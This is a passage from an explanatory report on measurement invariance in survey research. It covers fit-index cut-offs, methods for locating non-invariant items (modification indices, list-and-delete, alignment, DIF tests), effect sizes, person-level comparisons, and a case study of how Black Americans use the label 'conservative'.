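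The loadings pass easily. A change of 25.03 is less than one standard deviation above the 20 expected by chance, and CFI drops by only 0.001. For the intercepts, the chi-square change is almost 11 standard deviations too large, but CFI drops by only 0.008:

| Rule | Verdict on equal intercepts |
|---|---|
| Chi-square difference test | Reject |
| CFI drop of at most 0.002 (Meade and colleagues) | Reject |
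| CFI drop of at most 0.01 (Cheung and Rensvold) | Accept |
| Chen's combined rule | Accept on CFI and RMSEA; SRMR not in the table |
| CFI drop of at most 0.02 | Accept, but this limit was for loadings in many groups |

The rules are easier to compare in chi-square points. CFI is 1 minus the ratio of the model's excess chi-square (chi-square minus degrees of freedom) to the baseline model's. Han and Cao's figures imply a baseline excess of about 7,500, so a CFI drop of 0.002 corresponds to a chi-square increase of about 35, which is 15 more than the 20 expected by chance. A drop of 0.01 corresponds to an increase of about 95. The significance test rejects at 31.4, so in this sample the strict CFI rule (0.002) is nearly the same as the significance test, while the usual rule (0.01) allows an increase about three times as large.

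With ten times as many students and the same pattern of answers, the model's excess and the baseline's would both be about ten times as large, so CFI would stay near 0.956 and the conclusions based on it would stay the same. The chi-square change, however, would rise to several hundred.

Neither number shows how far apart the intercepts are. By a rough calculation, the excess at this step could come from one item whose intercept differs by about 0.6 of its residual standard deviation, or from 20 items whose intercepts each differ by little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The single large difference would badly distort a comparison that relied on that item, while the 20 small ones might hardly matter.

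Han and Cao concluded that scalar invariance held "approximately, rather than exactly", which is a fair description. They were mainly interested in relationships between the constructs, whose directions were consistent when they analysed the institutions separately. A researcher claiming that one institution's students were more engaged would have more reason to worry about the intercepts.

Others draw firmer conclusions from similar numbers. Sanseverino and colleagues compared 151 physicians with 546 other healthcare workers in northern Italy. CFI fell by 0.009 when they made the intercepts equal, and they described this as confirming scalar invariance. They had decided not to interpret chi-square because of the large sample. But 697 respondents is not an especially large sample, and chi-square rose by about 107 for 18 extra constraints. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) compares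 American and Singaporean respondents, reports a CFI drop of 0.0079, and accepts equal intercepts. *Student perceptions of artificial intelligence in higher education* reports a drop of 0.007 and describes the loadings and intercepts as "statistically equivalent". All three results would fail under a cutoff of 0.002.

Researchers sometimes accept an equality constraint even when the drop exceeds the lenient limit of 0.01. *Personal Recovery in the General Population* compared people with and without a history of common mental disorders and found a drop of 0.011 at the scalar step. It still concluded that scalar invariance held, because the excess was small and the other indices looked good. Considering several indices together is reasonable, but if researchers decide how to weigh them after seeing the results, the test becomes very hard to fail.

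### Hayduk's objection to the baseline

The sociologist Leslie Hayduk objects to starting with how much worse the fit becomes if the configural model already fits badly. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that equal coefficients in a wrong model show only that the model is wrong in the same way for each group about what produced the answers.

Gordon Cheung and Rebecca Lau analysed 12 survey questions about work, put to respondents in Britain and the United States in 1989. Their model had three factors, for job context, job content and the physical environment. The configural model had a chi-square of 399.6 on 102 degrees of freedom, about 20 standard deviations above the value expected if the model were exactly correct. They judged this fit acceptable, yet they then paid close attention to which equality constraints raised chi-square significantly, and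 about half of those rises were only 10 to 20 points.

Hayduk added the respondents' sex and age to the model. If the three factors account for the answers, sex and age should affect the answers only through them. For instance, women might report less hard physical work than men, but only to the extent that their whole work environment differed. In his replication, adding sex and age raised chi-square from 448.4 to 680.2 (on 138 degrees of freedom). Many of the links between sex, age and particular questions were stronger or weaker than the three factors allowed. Hayduk concluded that the questions probably reflected more factors, or different ones.

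The usual objection to relying on chi-square alone is that no simple model of human answers is exactly true, so the test will reject all of them if the sample is large enough. Goretzko (2023), in *Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis*, describes the alternative as measuring how much a model misfits instead of deciding whether it is the true one. Vandenberg and Lance likewise asked only that a model reproduce the data at least approximately. Hayduk submitted an earlier version of his article to *Organizational Research Methods*, which had published Cheung and Lau's analysis. The reviewers disagreed with relying on chi-square alone, and the journal rejected the article.

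A seriously wrong model can leave only small discrepancies in the covariances, and it may take a large sample to detect them. Hayduk therefore rejects the claim that large samples merely expose trivial errors. He has shown that a one-factor model can sometimes fit perfectly when three factors produced the data. This example weakens the case for fit indices, but it also means that a good chi-square result can't establish that a model is right.

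The reply is convincing about exact truth, because a model can be useful without being exactly true. But researchers who rely on approximate fit still need to show that the remaining misfit does not affect their comparison, and a CFI of 0.96 does not show this. Hayduk's check with outside variables is better evidence, and so is repeating the comparison with a plausible alternative model. The objection also applies to the difference test, because its usual reference values assume that the less constrained model is correct. Han and Cao's configural model does not strictly meet that condition, since its chi-square is about 8 standard deviations too high.

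### Cut-offs made for the model at hand

Even researchers who accept approximate fit have reason to distrust a single cut-off. According to *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, the spread of CFI and RMSEA changes varies with the model and the data, so a cut-off that works in one study may work badly in another. D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2022) found that how well both indices performed in models for ordered answers seemed to depend largely on the number of items in the scale. They recommended particular caution when testing items one at a time.

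The proposed remedy is to simulate the study at hand. The software takes the researcher's model and sample size and generates many artificial data sets, some without a violation and others with one of a chosen size. It then looks for the change in fit that best separates the two kinds. *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models* (McNeish and Wolf, 2024) extended the version of this approach that judges a single model's fit to a much wider range of models. The researcher still has to accept some size of violation as worth detecting, but this is at least a decision about the items, and readers can dispute it.

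Equivalence tests address a different weakness. An ordinary test starts by assuming equality, so the constraint passes by default when a study has too few respondents. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is too large to tolerate, and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. The earlier intercept difference was 0.05 points. If anything up to 0.2 is tolerable, a study with 20,000 people per group establishes equivalence, because the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. With 200 per group, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, just past the limit, so equivalence is not established. The ordinary test gave the opposite results, rejecting equality in the large study but not in the small one.

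*Generalizability of Dynamic Fit Index, Equivalence Testing* (2023) used simulations to compare both approaches with the traditional fixed benchmarks. Both distinguished correct models from incorrect ones better than the benchmarks did, and the tailored cut-offs seemed to depend least on irrelevant features of the model. But the simulations concerned the fit of a whole model, so they are only indirect evidence about the change in fit from one invariance step to the next.

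### How often anyone checks

Most published comparisons are never tested for invariance, so the choice of cut-off doesn't arise. Esther Maassen and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, examined 426 psychology articles with open data and found 929 comparisons of groups or time points in 96 of them. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4 per cent of these comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the reported tests. They then ran 174 tests themselves where the data gave enough statistical power. Only 26 per cent reached scalar invariance, and 58 per cent failed completely. Articles with open data may not be typical, but researchers who keep their data private probably don't test invariance much more often.

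Readers often lack the information to run the tests themselves. Goos and colleagues checked the reporting of 77 measures and found that the original studies gave everything needed to reuse the measure in 5.2 per cent of cases, and the replications in 45.5 per cent. For the seven measures whose invariance they could test across laboratories and conditions, the difference test rejected equal intercepts every time. Constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered CFI by more than 0.08 for four of the seven, which is a failure under any of the published rules. For the other three, CFI fell by between 0.010 and 0.017, so the verdict again depends on the cut-off.

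## Finding the items at fault and comparing groups with the rest

A failed test of equal intercepts shows only that at least one item's intercept differs between the groups. The next step is to find which items differ, because the rest may still support a comparison. This is difficult because researchers can't judge any item without first assuming that some other item has the same intercept in every group.

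### The reference-item problem

Suppose two groups answer three items about job satisfaction. All loadings are 1 and the groups are equally satisfied on average. Every intercept is 4 except item 1's in group B, which is 4.5, perhaps because a translator chose a milder wording. The mean answers are then 4, 4 and 4 in group A, and 4.5, 4 and 4 in group B.

To compare latent means, the researcher needs a reference item whose loading and intercept are the same in both groups. The result depends on which item that is:

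| Reference item | Estimated latent difference (B minus A) | Estimated intercept differences, items 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Item 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |

A researcher who picks item 1 finds a difference in satisfaction that does not exist and wrongly concludes that the two sound items are at fault. Both versions of the model reproduce the six means exactly, so the researcher cannot use fit to choose between them. Averaging the three answers without the model also gives a false gap, of 0.17.

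Loadings have the same problem. If item 1 had a loading of 0.5 in group B and the researcher fixed it at 1 in both groups, the other two loadings would come out as 2 in group B.

Fixing the variance of the latent variable at 1 in both groups would avoid the need to choose an item. *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items*, a study of a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, rejects this because it assumes that the groups vary equally, a claim about people that researchers test later in the sequence. The study instead chose, for each factor, the item whose loadings were most similar in the two groups. This is sensible for loadings, but it does not protect against an unequal intercept. In the example, all three items have identical loadings in both groups, so item 1 would look as good a choice as the others.

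### Modification indices

Many researchers put off the choice by starting from a model in which all the loadings, or all the intercepts, are equal across groups. The software then calculates a modification index for each constraint, which estimates how far chi-square would fall without that constraint. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Equivalence/Invariance*, describes the usual routine, in which the researcher frees a parameter with a large index, refits the model, and repeats these steps until the fit is adequate.

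Suppose each group has 300 people and every residual variance is 1. Without sampling error, constraining the three intercepts to be equal across groups adds about 25 to chi-square, and the estimated latent difference is a compromise of 0.17. Freeing item 1 would remove all 25 points, while freeing item 2 or item 3 would remove only about 6, so the largest index correctly identifies item 1.

Now suppose that item 2 has the same fault, so that group B's means are 4.5, 4.5 and 4. The compromise rises to 0.33. Freeing item 3 would now remove all 25 points, while freeing either faulty item would remove only about 6. The researcher therefore frees item 3, the only sound item, and wrongly reports that group B is half a point more satisfied. Cheung explains that each index assumes all the other constraints are correct, so it can point to the wrong items when more than one is at fault.

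A better statistic would not solve this, because different causes can produce exactly the same mean answers. The means are the same if the groups are equally satisfied and two items are half a point too high in group B, or if group B is more satisfied and one item is half a point too low there. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to make an assumption, usually that most items are sound, or use outside information such as a translator's notes. All the methods below that use only the answers make some version of this assumption.

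Cheung also objects that when two indices are nearly equal, the final set of faulty items can depend on which constraint the researcher happens to drop first. Another objection is that with many groups and large samples, many indices are large, so the researcher makes a long series of changes and can easily end up with a wrong model.

Some researchers compare the loadings directly instead. *Is traditional back translation enough?*, a study of translation methods for an autism screening questionnaire, compared each item's loadings between two groups in the configural model. The loadings of twenty items differed by more than 0.1 beyond the average standard error, and the researchers freed all twenty. The size of such differences depends on how the researcher sets each factor's scale, so a poor reference item can inflate many of them at once. Freeing twenty loadings also leaves fewer constrained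 items for comparing the groups.

### Comparing items in pairs

The ratio of two items' loadings does not depend on which item is the reference. If three loadings are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio of the second to the third is 1.6, and it remains 1.6 if the researcher rescales all the loadings so that the third is 1. The factor-ratio test therefore checks, for every pair of items, whether this ratio is the same in both groups. If a pair fails, at least one of the two items is not invariant, but the test does not identify which.

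The list-and-delete method combines the results of the pairwise tests without requiring any one item to serve as the reference throughout. The researcher lists every set of two or more items and deletes each set that contains a failed pair. Four items form eleven sets. If item 1 fails with each of the others and all the other pairs pass, the researcher deletes seven sets, and the largest one left contains items 2, 3 and 4.

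The same logic applies to intercepts once the loadings are equal. If items 1 and 2 are each half a point too high in group B and items 3 and 4 are unbiased, items 1 and 2 agree with each other, and so do items 3 and 4. This leaves two sets of equal size. Items 1 and 2 imply a latent difference of 0.5, while items 3 and 4 imply none.

In 2012, Gordon Cheung and Rebecca Lau proposed direct comparison as one way to test each pair of an item and a reference item. The software fits the configural model to many bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original respondents. It then forms a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' loadings or intercepts. If the interval excludes 0, the item fails the test with that reference item. Cheung notes that converting the intercepts from one reference item to another is cumbersome and easily leads to mistakes, that the method compares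 only two groups, and that its bootstrap does not suit data in which people are nested in larger units, such as employees in firms.

Cheung's MEI package for the statistics program R addresses these drawbacks. It refits the model with each item in turn as the reference and forms the intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples or from a million simulated sets of parameters. With more than two groups, it compares every pair and applies list-and-delete to the groups as well. It then recommends the model with the fewest free loadings and intercepts, breaking ties by fit. In the tie described above, both models fit perfectly in the population, so chance would determine which one it recommends.

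Cheung illustrates the package with simulated answers from 400 people in each of seven European regions, based on a survey of working conditions. Thirteen items measured work-life conflict, engagement and well-being. Making each item's intercept equal across regions lowered CFI by 0.028. Letting eight intercepts differ from the values shared by the other regions, as the package recommended, reduced the drop to 0.008.

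The results for engagement, which had only three items, show why an overall verdict is not enough. The largest difference in mean engagement was 0.20, between the Continental and Southern regions (p < 0.001). But the only item with equal intercepts in both regions was the one the model used as the reference, so the package classified the two means as not comparable. The Continental and South East regions had equal intercepts on all three items, so researchers could compare their means normally.

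The recommended model also depends on how strict the pairwise tests are. In the same data, an overall test rejected equal loadings (chi-square rose by 140 for 60 constraints), but the package, testing each pair at the 0.001 level, recommended keeping every loading equal. Strict levels prevent many false alarms when there are many pairs, but they also miss real differences.

### Alignment and approximate invariance

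With 16 groups, each item has 120 pairs of groups to compare, and testing them one at a time becomes unwieldy. Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén developed the alignment method for such cases. It starts from the configural model, in which the researcher can assign a group any latent mean and variance without changing the fit, because the loadings and intercepts adjust to compensate. Alignment chooses the means and variances that make the groups' loadings and intercepts as similar as possible.

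How it measures similarity matters. The penalty for each difference is roughly the square root of its size. For the three-item example with one faulty item:

| Latent difference | Intercept differences | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.17 | 0.33, −0.17, −0.17 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.41 |

The correct answer has the smallest penalty because, with a square root, one large difference adds less to the penalty than several smaller ones. If two of the three items were faulty, a latent difference of 0.5 would have the smallest penalty, and alignment would be wrong in the same way as the modification indices.

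Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that intercepts are never exactly equal. The researcher gives their difference a prior distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, instead of fixing it at 0. Differences of up to about 0.2 are then unremarkable, and the estimates move further from 0 only with strong enough evidence in the data. This works well when many small differences roughly cancel out, but badly when there is one large difference. A normal prior in effect penalises squared differences, and in the three-item example the sum of squares is smallest at a latent difference of 0.17. With a large sample, the researcher would therefore get the same false gap as from simply averaging the answers. Item 1 would still stand out, with an intercept difference of 0.33 against −0.17 for each of the others, and could then be freed. The researcher must also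 choose the width of the prior. A very narrow prior is nearly the same as exact equality, while a very wide one leaves the latent difference almost undetermined.

Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023), in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, cite simulations in which alignment gave reliable comparisons of latent means as long as fewer than about 25 per cent of the loadings or intercepts were non-invariant. They applied the method to 30,215 American adults' answers to an eight-item depression questionnaire, dividing the respondents by age, gender, race and education into 16 groups, which gave 128 loadings and 128 intercepts. After alignment, 31 loadings (24 per cent) and 6 intercepts (5 per cent) differed significantly from those of the other groups, and they concluded that the questionnaire works similarly across the groups.

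One more non-invariant loading would have brought the share to exactly 25 per cent, so the conclusion about loadings is not very secure. All six non-invariant intercepts were in the eight larger groups, which had between 2,679 and 4,195 members. The eight groups of Black respondents had between 209 and 639. Since the method relies on significance tests, these groups may simply have been too small for it to detect a difference. Finding no non-invariant intercepts among the 209 older Black men without a degree is therefore little evidence that the questionnaire works for them.

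Cintron and colleagues recommend alignment for comparing latent means and suggest other methods for studying a particular item. Cheung warns that alignment evaluates loadings and intercepts separately, so software can list a group's intercept as invariant even when its loading is not. A comparison of means that relies on such an item is misleading. *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups* (Gordon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends alignment to items with several ordered categories.

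### Differential item functioning

Test developers look for differential item functioning one question at a time, after matching people from the two groups on ability. *Novel Approaches to Assess Measurement Invariance* (Kolbe, 2022) relates their terms to the factor model. Uniform differential item functioning, where the gap between the groups is the same at every level of the construct, corresponds to unequal intercepts. Non-uniform differential item functioning, where the gap changes with the level, corresponds to unequal loadings.

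The Mantel-Haenszel test does the matching with the total score. The researcher sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups within each band:

| Total score | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 2 |
| High | 80 of 100 | 100 of 150 | 2 |

Among low scorers, the odds of a correct answer are 40 to 60 in group A and 25 to 75 in group B, so group A's odds are twice as high. Among high scorers, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, so group A's are again twice as high. The test combines the odds ratios from the two score bands into one, here 2, and checks whether it differs from 1 by more than chance. If the question favoured group A among low scorers and group B among high scorers, the combined ratio could be close to 1, and the test would miss both differences.

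Logistic regression can detect both patterns:

log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × score × group

If b2 is not 0, the question favours one group, and if b3 is not 0, the advantage changes with the score. Neither test requires a factor model, and both run quickly on hundreds of questions, which is largely why they appeal to testing companies.

These tests are weak because they match people on the observed score instead of the latent value. If other questions also favour group A, the score overstates group A's ability, and a sound question can appear to favour group B. Researchers therefore remove suspect questions from the score and run the tests again. A subtler error remains even when every other question is sound. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, cites a 1993 finding by Robin Shealy and William Stout that matching on observed scores distorts the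 results if the groups really differ in average ability. In that case, people with the same score but from different groups differ in average ability, for reasons that Sočan explains and that are discussed below.

Item response theory models the chance of each answer as a curve that depends on the latent value, so it doesn't require matching respondents on the score. The researcher fits separate curves for the two groups and compares them. But the comparison requires some items that are known to be invariant, which test developers call anchors, so the reference-item problem returns.

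Another approach keeps everyone in one sample and adds the group to the factor model as a predictor. Kolbe studies restricted factor analysis, in which the model for an item is:

answer = intercept + loading × latent value + b × V + c × latent value × V + residual

V is a background variable, such as group membership. In the worked example at the start, the intercept was 4 in group A and 3.5 in group B, and the loading was 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If V is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, then b, the difference in intercepts, and c, the difference in loadings, are both −0.5. A non-zero b is a uniform difference, and a non-zero c is a non-uniform one.

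Because the model doesn't split the sample, V can be a continuous variable such as age, and several variables can enter together. With multiple-group models, a researcher would have to cut age into bands, which loses information. The model also has fewer parameters to estimate, so researchers can use it to detect differences in samples too small to divide. However, restricted factor analysis assumes equal residual variances across groups and, in its traditional form, equal variances of the latent variable. Moderated nonlinear factor analysis drops these assumptions by letting the variances change with V as well.

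### When nobody knows the groups

All these methods require the researcher to name the groups, but the people who read an item differently may not share a nationality, age or sex. In a factor mixture model, the researcher specifies only the number of hidden classes. The software estimates the loadings and intercepts for each class and each person's probability of belonging to it.

A mixture model can separate explanations that predict the same average answers. In one of the earlier examples, a mixed group in which half the people had no view and always marked 3 had the same expected answers as a group that was merely cautious with the form. The cautious group's answers spread around a single line, while half the mixed group's answers stay at 3 whatever those people say elsewhere in the questionnaire. With several items, the model can detect this pattern and show which respondents probably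 belong to which class.

Researchers can easily over-interpret the classes. A two-class model can fit skewed answers from a single population better than a one-class model does. A class may also consist of people who use the ends of the scale rather than people who understand the item differently. The evidence for a hidden group is stronger if the same classes appear in a second sample and if membership predicts something outside the questionnaire.

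### How large the difference is

With enough respondents, the methods above will find differences too small to matter. A widely used effect size, dMACS, expresses the difference between two groups on an item in standard deviations. To compute it, the researcher takes the gap between the groups' expected answers at each latent level, squares it, averages the squares over the people in one group, takes the square root, and divides by the item's standard deviation.

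For the item with lines 4 + latent value and 3.5 + 0.5 × latent value, the gap between the lines is 0.5 + 0.5 × latent value. If the latent variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared gap is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its square root is about 0.71. With residual variances of 1, the item's pooled standard deviation is about 1.27. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a dMACS of about 0.55. The R function *item.noninvar* calculates dMACS.

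Because dMACS squares the gap between groups, it doesn't show which group an item favours. If one item favours group A and another favours group B by the same amount, both have a substantial dMACS, although their biases cancel in the average score. The signed gap is therefore more informative for comparing averages. *A New Effect Size Statistic for Measurement Non-Invariance With Multiple Groups* presents fMACS, which covers more than two groups and several grouping variables at once. fMACS also has a version for whole tests, which shows how much differences in single items affect the total score.

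### What to do with the items at fault

The simplest remedy is to drop the item. In the earlier example with five questions about work, group A was half a unit more satisfied, but its mean answer to "My pay is fair" was 0.60 higher than that difference could explain. Without that item, the average gap is 0.40, which is the gap expected from the other four loadings and a half-unit difference in satisfaction. But if pay is part of what the researcher means by job satisfaction, the remaining items measure something narrower. Dropping items also makes the score less reliable, particularly when there were only a few to begin with.

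Under partial invariance, the researcher keeps the item but lets its intercept or loading differ between groups. The four other items determine the latent difference, correctly estimated as half a unit, and the pay item still helps to estimate satisfaction within each group. Kolbe notes that this works only if the researcher has correctly detected and modelled the violations. The correction also applies only to latent means, so someone who averages all five answers from a partially invariant questionnaire will still find the biased gap of 0.49.

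Researchers haven't agreed on how many invariant items make a comparison safe. One is clearly too few, because it is the reference item and the data can't test it. With two, researchers can check only whether the items agree with each other, and they will also agree if both have the same fault. Cheung's package sets a lenient minimum of two invariant items for a comparison.

Researchers can also try to explain the difference with another variable. Van de Schoot and colleagues describe work by Joop Hox and others on surveys that use different modes, such as the web or an interview, for different respondents. The mode may change how people answer, and different people may choose different modes. The researchers could partly explain and correct for the non-invariance by modelling these influences. This is more informative than freeing a parameter because it gives a reason for the difference,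 but it requires having measured the right variable.

Sometimes no correction is good enough. Van De Schoot and colleagues also describe a study by Miriam Lommen and others of soldiers who reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress before and after serving in Iraq or Afghanistan. The thresholds at which soldiers moved from one answer to the next had shifted so much that the researchers judged a comparison over time virtually impossible and recommended treating the scores before and after as measures of separate constructs. A corrected estimate of change would have depended almost entirely on assumptions about which items had stayed the same.

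In less extreme cases, it helps to run the comparison several times: with all the items, without the suspect ones, and with a different set treated as invariant. If group A is more satisfied each time, a dispute about one item does not affect the conclusion. If the sign of the difference changes, the researcher should report that the data do not show which group is more satisfied.

### What happens when researchers ignore the difference

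How far faulty items shift a group's mean depends on the proportion of items with the fault. One intercept that is 0.5 too high raises the average of three items by 0.17 and the average of ten by 0.05. If every item has the same fault, the average shifts by the fault's full size. Faults in opposite directions offset each other.

*Measurement invariance across chronic conditions* measured how much non-invariant items change group comparisons, using real data from a questionnaire on how patients manage long-term illness. Between men and women, two scales had one non-invariant item each, and these changed the estimated differences by no more than 0.13 standard deviations. The effects were larger between patients with different diseases on a scale of active engagement in life. Orthopaedic and rheumatic patients differed by 0.59 standard deviations after correction for the non-invariant items,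 and ignoring those items changed the estimated latent difference by 0.27. For orthopaedic and asthma patients, the corrected difference was only 0.20, and ignoring the non-invariant items changed it by 0.28, more than the difference itself. Dropping the items reduced the error in the simple score from 0.32 to 0.09 in the comparison with rheumatic patients, but only from 0.27 to 0.17 in the comparison with asthma patients.

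Unequal loadings distort regression slopes, and the direction depends on whether the questionnaire measures the outcome or the predictor. In the earlier example, satisfaction was the outcome and experience the predictor, and the slope looked too small in the group with the lower loading. If satisfaction is the predictor, for example of how long people stay in the job, the slope in that group looks too large. Suppose a researcher averages three items whose loadings are all 1 in group A, but one item's loading is 0.5 in group B. When satisfaction rises by one unit, the average rises by 1 point in group A and by 0.83 in group B, so each point on group B's scale represents more satisfaction. Apart from random error, the slope in group B then looks 20 per cent too steep. Unequal intercepts do not change slopes within a group.

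Selection decisions can magnify a small bias. Suppose the three items with one faulty intercept measure suitability for a job instead of satisfaction, and the latent variance and all the residual variances are 1. The two groups are equally suitable, but their average scores differ by 0.17. If an employer accepts everyone who scores at least 1.5 points above group A's mean, about 9.7 per cent of group A and 12.4 per cent of group B pass. Members of group B are therefore more than a quarter more likely to be accepted. A report that gave only the difference in means would make the bias look negligible.

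### Comparing two people instead of two groups

Even when loadings and intercepts are equal, the same total score can mean different things for two people. Scalar invariance concerns the expected score of people with the same latent value, but employers and clinicians know the score and want to infer the latent value. Sočan asks when people with the same sum score have the same expected latent value regardless of their group, and calls this equality person comparison invariance.

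The answer uses coefficient omega (ω), the share of the variance in sum scores that the latent variable explains. For someone in a group with latent mean κ:

expected latent value = κ × (1 − ω) + ω × C

C is the latent value that the score would imply if there were no residuals. It equals the sum score minus the sum of the intercepts, all divided by the sum of the loadings. Because part of every score is noise, the best estimate of the person's latent value lies between C and the average of their group. The estimate is closer to the group average when the questionnaire is noisier.

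Suppose ω is 0.8 in both groups, κ is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and one person from each group has a score that corresponds to C = 1. The expected latent value is 0.8 for the person from A and 0.9 for the person from B. Every item works identically in both groups, yet equal scores do not imply equal expected values. This is why tests of differential item functioning that match people on observed scores give misleading results when the groups differ in ability.

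Unequal reliability has a different effect. If both means are 0 but ω is 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, a score with C = 2 implies 1.8 in group A and 1.4 in group B, while a score with C = −2 implies −1.8 and −1.4. There is no difference at the mean, but the error grows towards both ends of the scale, where selection and diagnosis usually take place.

When scalar invariance holds, person comparison invariance requires equal latent means and equal omegas across groups. Strict invariance, which Meredith considered necessary for fair selection, does not guarantee this, because groups with equal residual variances can still have different latent means. Questionnaire design cannot guarantee equal latent means either, because they depend on the people who answer.

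Sočan's examples suggest that the error is often small. He reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, for which scalar invariance fitted well across levels of education. The more educated group's mean was 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its reliability (omega) was 0.79, against 0.84 for the less educated group. Below a score of about 33, more educated people had higher expected resilience than less educated people with the same score. Sočan tentatively treats a bias of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the difference exceeded that only at scores of 12 or lower.

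He also calculated the error for other cases, with omegas in the reference group between 0.7 and 0.9 and scores within two standard deviations of that group's mean. When the latent means differed by at most 0.2 and the omegas by at most 0.05, the error was always below the limit. When the means differed by 0.5 and the omegas were unequal, the error became noticeable at one end of the scale. These calculations assume straight-line relationships and continuous answers, so they are less accurate for items with few options.

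Sočan recommends more reliable questionnaires, because the error disappears as omega approaches 1. An employer could instead correct each score using the formula, but two applicants from different groups who gave identical answers would then receive different scores.

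## Finding out whether respondents understand the item differently

The methods in the previous section identify items that behave differently in two groups, but they don't explain why. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests that this limitation may be why researchers so rarely test invariance. In a common model of how people answer surveys, which Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) describe in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant facts and beliefs, forms a judgment, and then picks an option. The cause could lie at any of these steps. A difference in meaning arises at the first step and a response style mostly at the last. A factor model uses only the option picked, so researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart.

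### What "conservative" means to Black Americans

American surveys often ask people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Up to half of Black Americans call themselves conservative in national surveys, according to *'Black Conservatism' and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*, a research summary from CDDRL, a Stanford University centre. Yet Black Americans overwhelmingly support the Democrats, the more liberal of the two main parties. In polls from August 2025 to March 2026, 61 per cent of Black conservatives still planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress, against 6 per cent of white conservatives, as the magazine The Argument reports in *Black conservatives used to vote for Democrats. Will they always?* (2026).

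Political scientists had mostly used group identity to explain why Black respondents who call themselves conservative vote Democratic. They held that these respondents really are conservative but vote Democratic out of a shared commitment to racial progress, or because their community would disapprove if they didn't. In *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"*, Hakeem Jefferson (2024) argues instead that many Black respondents are unfamiliar with the words "liberal" and "conservative" and misapply them.

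He used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. From 1972 to 2016, the correlation between party and ideological label averaged 0.44 among white respondents and 0.12 among Black respondents. By 2016 the figures were 0.73 and 0.001, so a Black respondent's label gave practically no information about party. In 2012, 30 per cent of Black respondents rated Barack Obama as conservative, and 29 per cent rated Mitt Romney, his Republican opponent, as liberal. When the survey asked them to place themselves, 41 per cent said they didn't know, compared with 19 per cent of white respondents. (The correlations presumably leave these people out, and with them many of those least familiar with the terms.)

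Jefferson then built a familiarity scale from five items, which tested whether respondents identified the Democrats and their presidential nominee as liberal, the Republicans and their nominee as conservative, and the Republicans as the more conservative party. Among Black respondents, those with higher scores were less likely to call themselves conservative. Those who scored high and still chose the label were more likely to be Republicans. The Argument notes that at the lowest scores, the label had either no relationship with party or a negative one. White respondents were much more familiar with the terms, but their familiarity did not predict which label they chose.

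The two explanations make different predictions about Black Americans who know the terms well. If group loyalty keeps conservatives in the Democratic Party, people who know what "conservative" means should still choose that label and vote Democratic. If the mismatch comes from unfamiliarity with the terms, it should shrink as familiarity rises, and it did. CDDRL reports that the results held when Jefferson controlled for religiosity and other signs of social conservatism, and for the interviewer's race, which matters if people hide Republican sympathies from a Black interviewer. Some of his models also controlled for whether respondents could name the offices various politicians held, a rough measure of general political knowledge.

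Group identity still explains part of the pattern, and Jefferson accepts that some Black conservatives fear social consequences if they leave the party. The Argument cites a 2022 study by Julian Wamble and others in which Black respondents were more likely to identify as Democrats, and to donate to Obama, when the interviewer was Black. Its polls also show that some people apply the label accurately. Black voters were 12 percentage points less likely than voters overall to support equal legal status for same-sex marriages, though they were more liberal on affirmative action and policing. The political scientist Tasha Philpot said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that a vote between two parties hides a good deal of diversity in Black political opinion.

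The familiarity scale records only whether people apply the labels to parties as political scientists do. A respondent who takes "conservative" to mean devout or careful with money may therefore score as low as someone for whom the word means nothing, although the first has an attitude that the item measures and the second does not. Jefferson's evidence is also observational, and people who follow party politics closely may both learn the terms and bring their own label into line with their party. It is still much more informative than a failed invariance test would have been, because it gives a reason for the failure and shows that the useful division is within the group, between people who know the terms and people who don't.

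### Asking people what they had in mind

Researchers can use cognitive interviews to learn what a respondent takes a word to mean. The interviewer asks the survey question and has the respondent think aloud while answering, or follows up with questions such as "What does 'conservative' mean to you here?" and "How did you arrive at 5?" If a reply is vague, the interviewer can keep asking until it is clear whether the respondent was thinking of churchgoing, tax cuts or nothing in particular.

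Such interviews take time, so a study may include only a few dozen people, often recruited near the researchers. The interviews are a good way to discover that some people read an item a particular way, but not to estimate whether 5 or 50 per cent of a population does. Comparing countries is also hard because the interviewers differ as well as the respondents.

Web probing drops the follow-up questions in order to reach more respondents. Respondents answer a closed question and then, in an open text box on the next screen, reply to a probe about what a term means, why they chose their answer, or which examples they had in mind. For the three immigration items from the start of this report, the probe could be "Which immigrants were you thinking of?" Researchers sort the replies into categories and compare each category's share across groups, which would show whether Germans mostly thought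 of refugees and Americans of farm workers.

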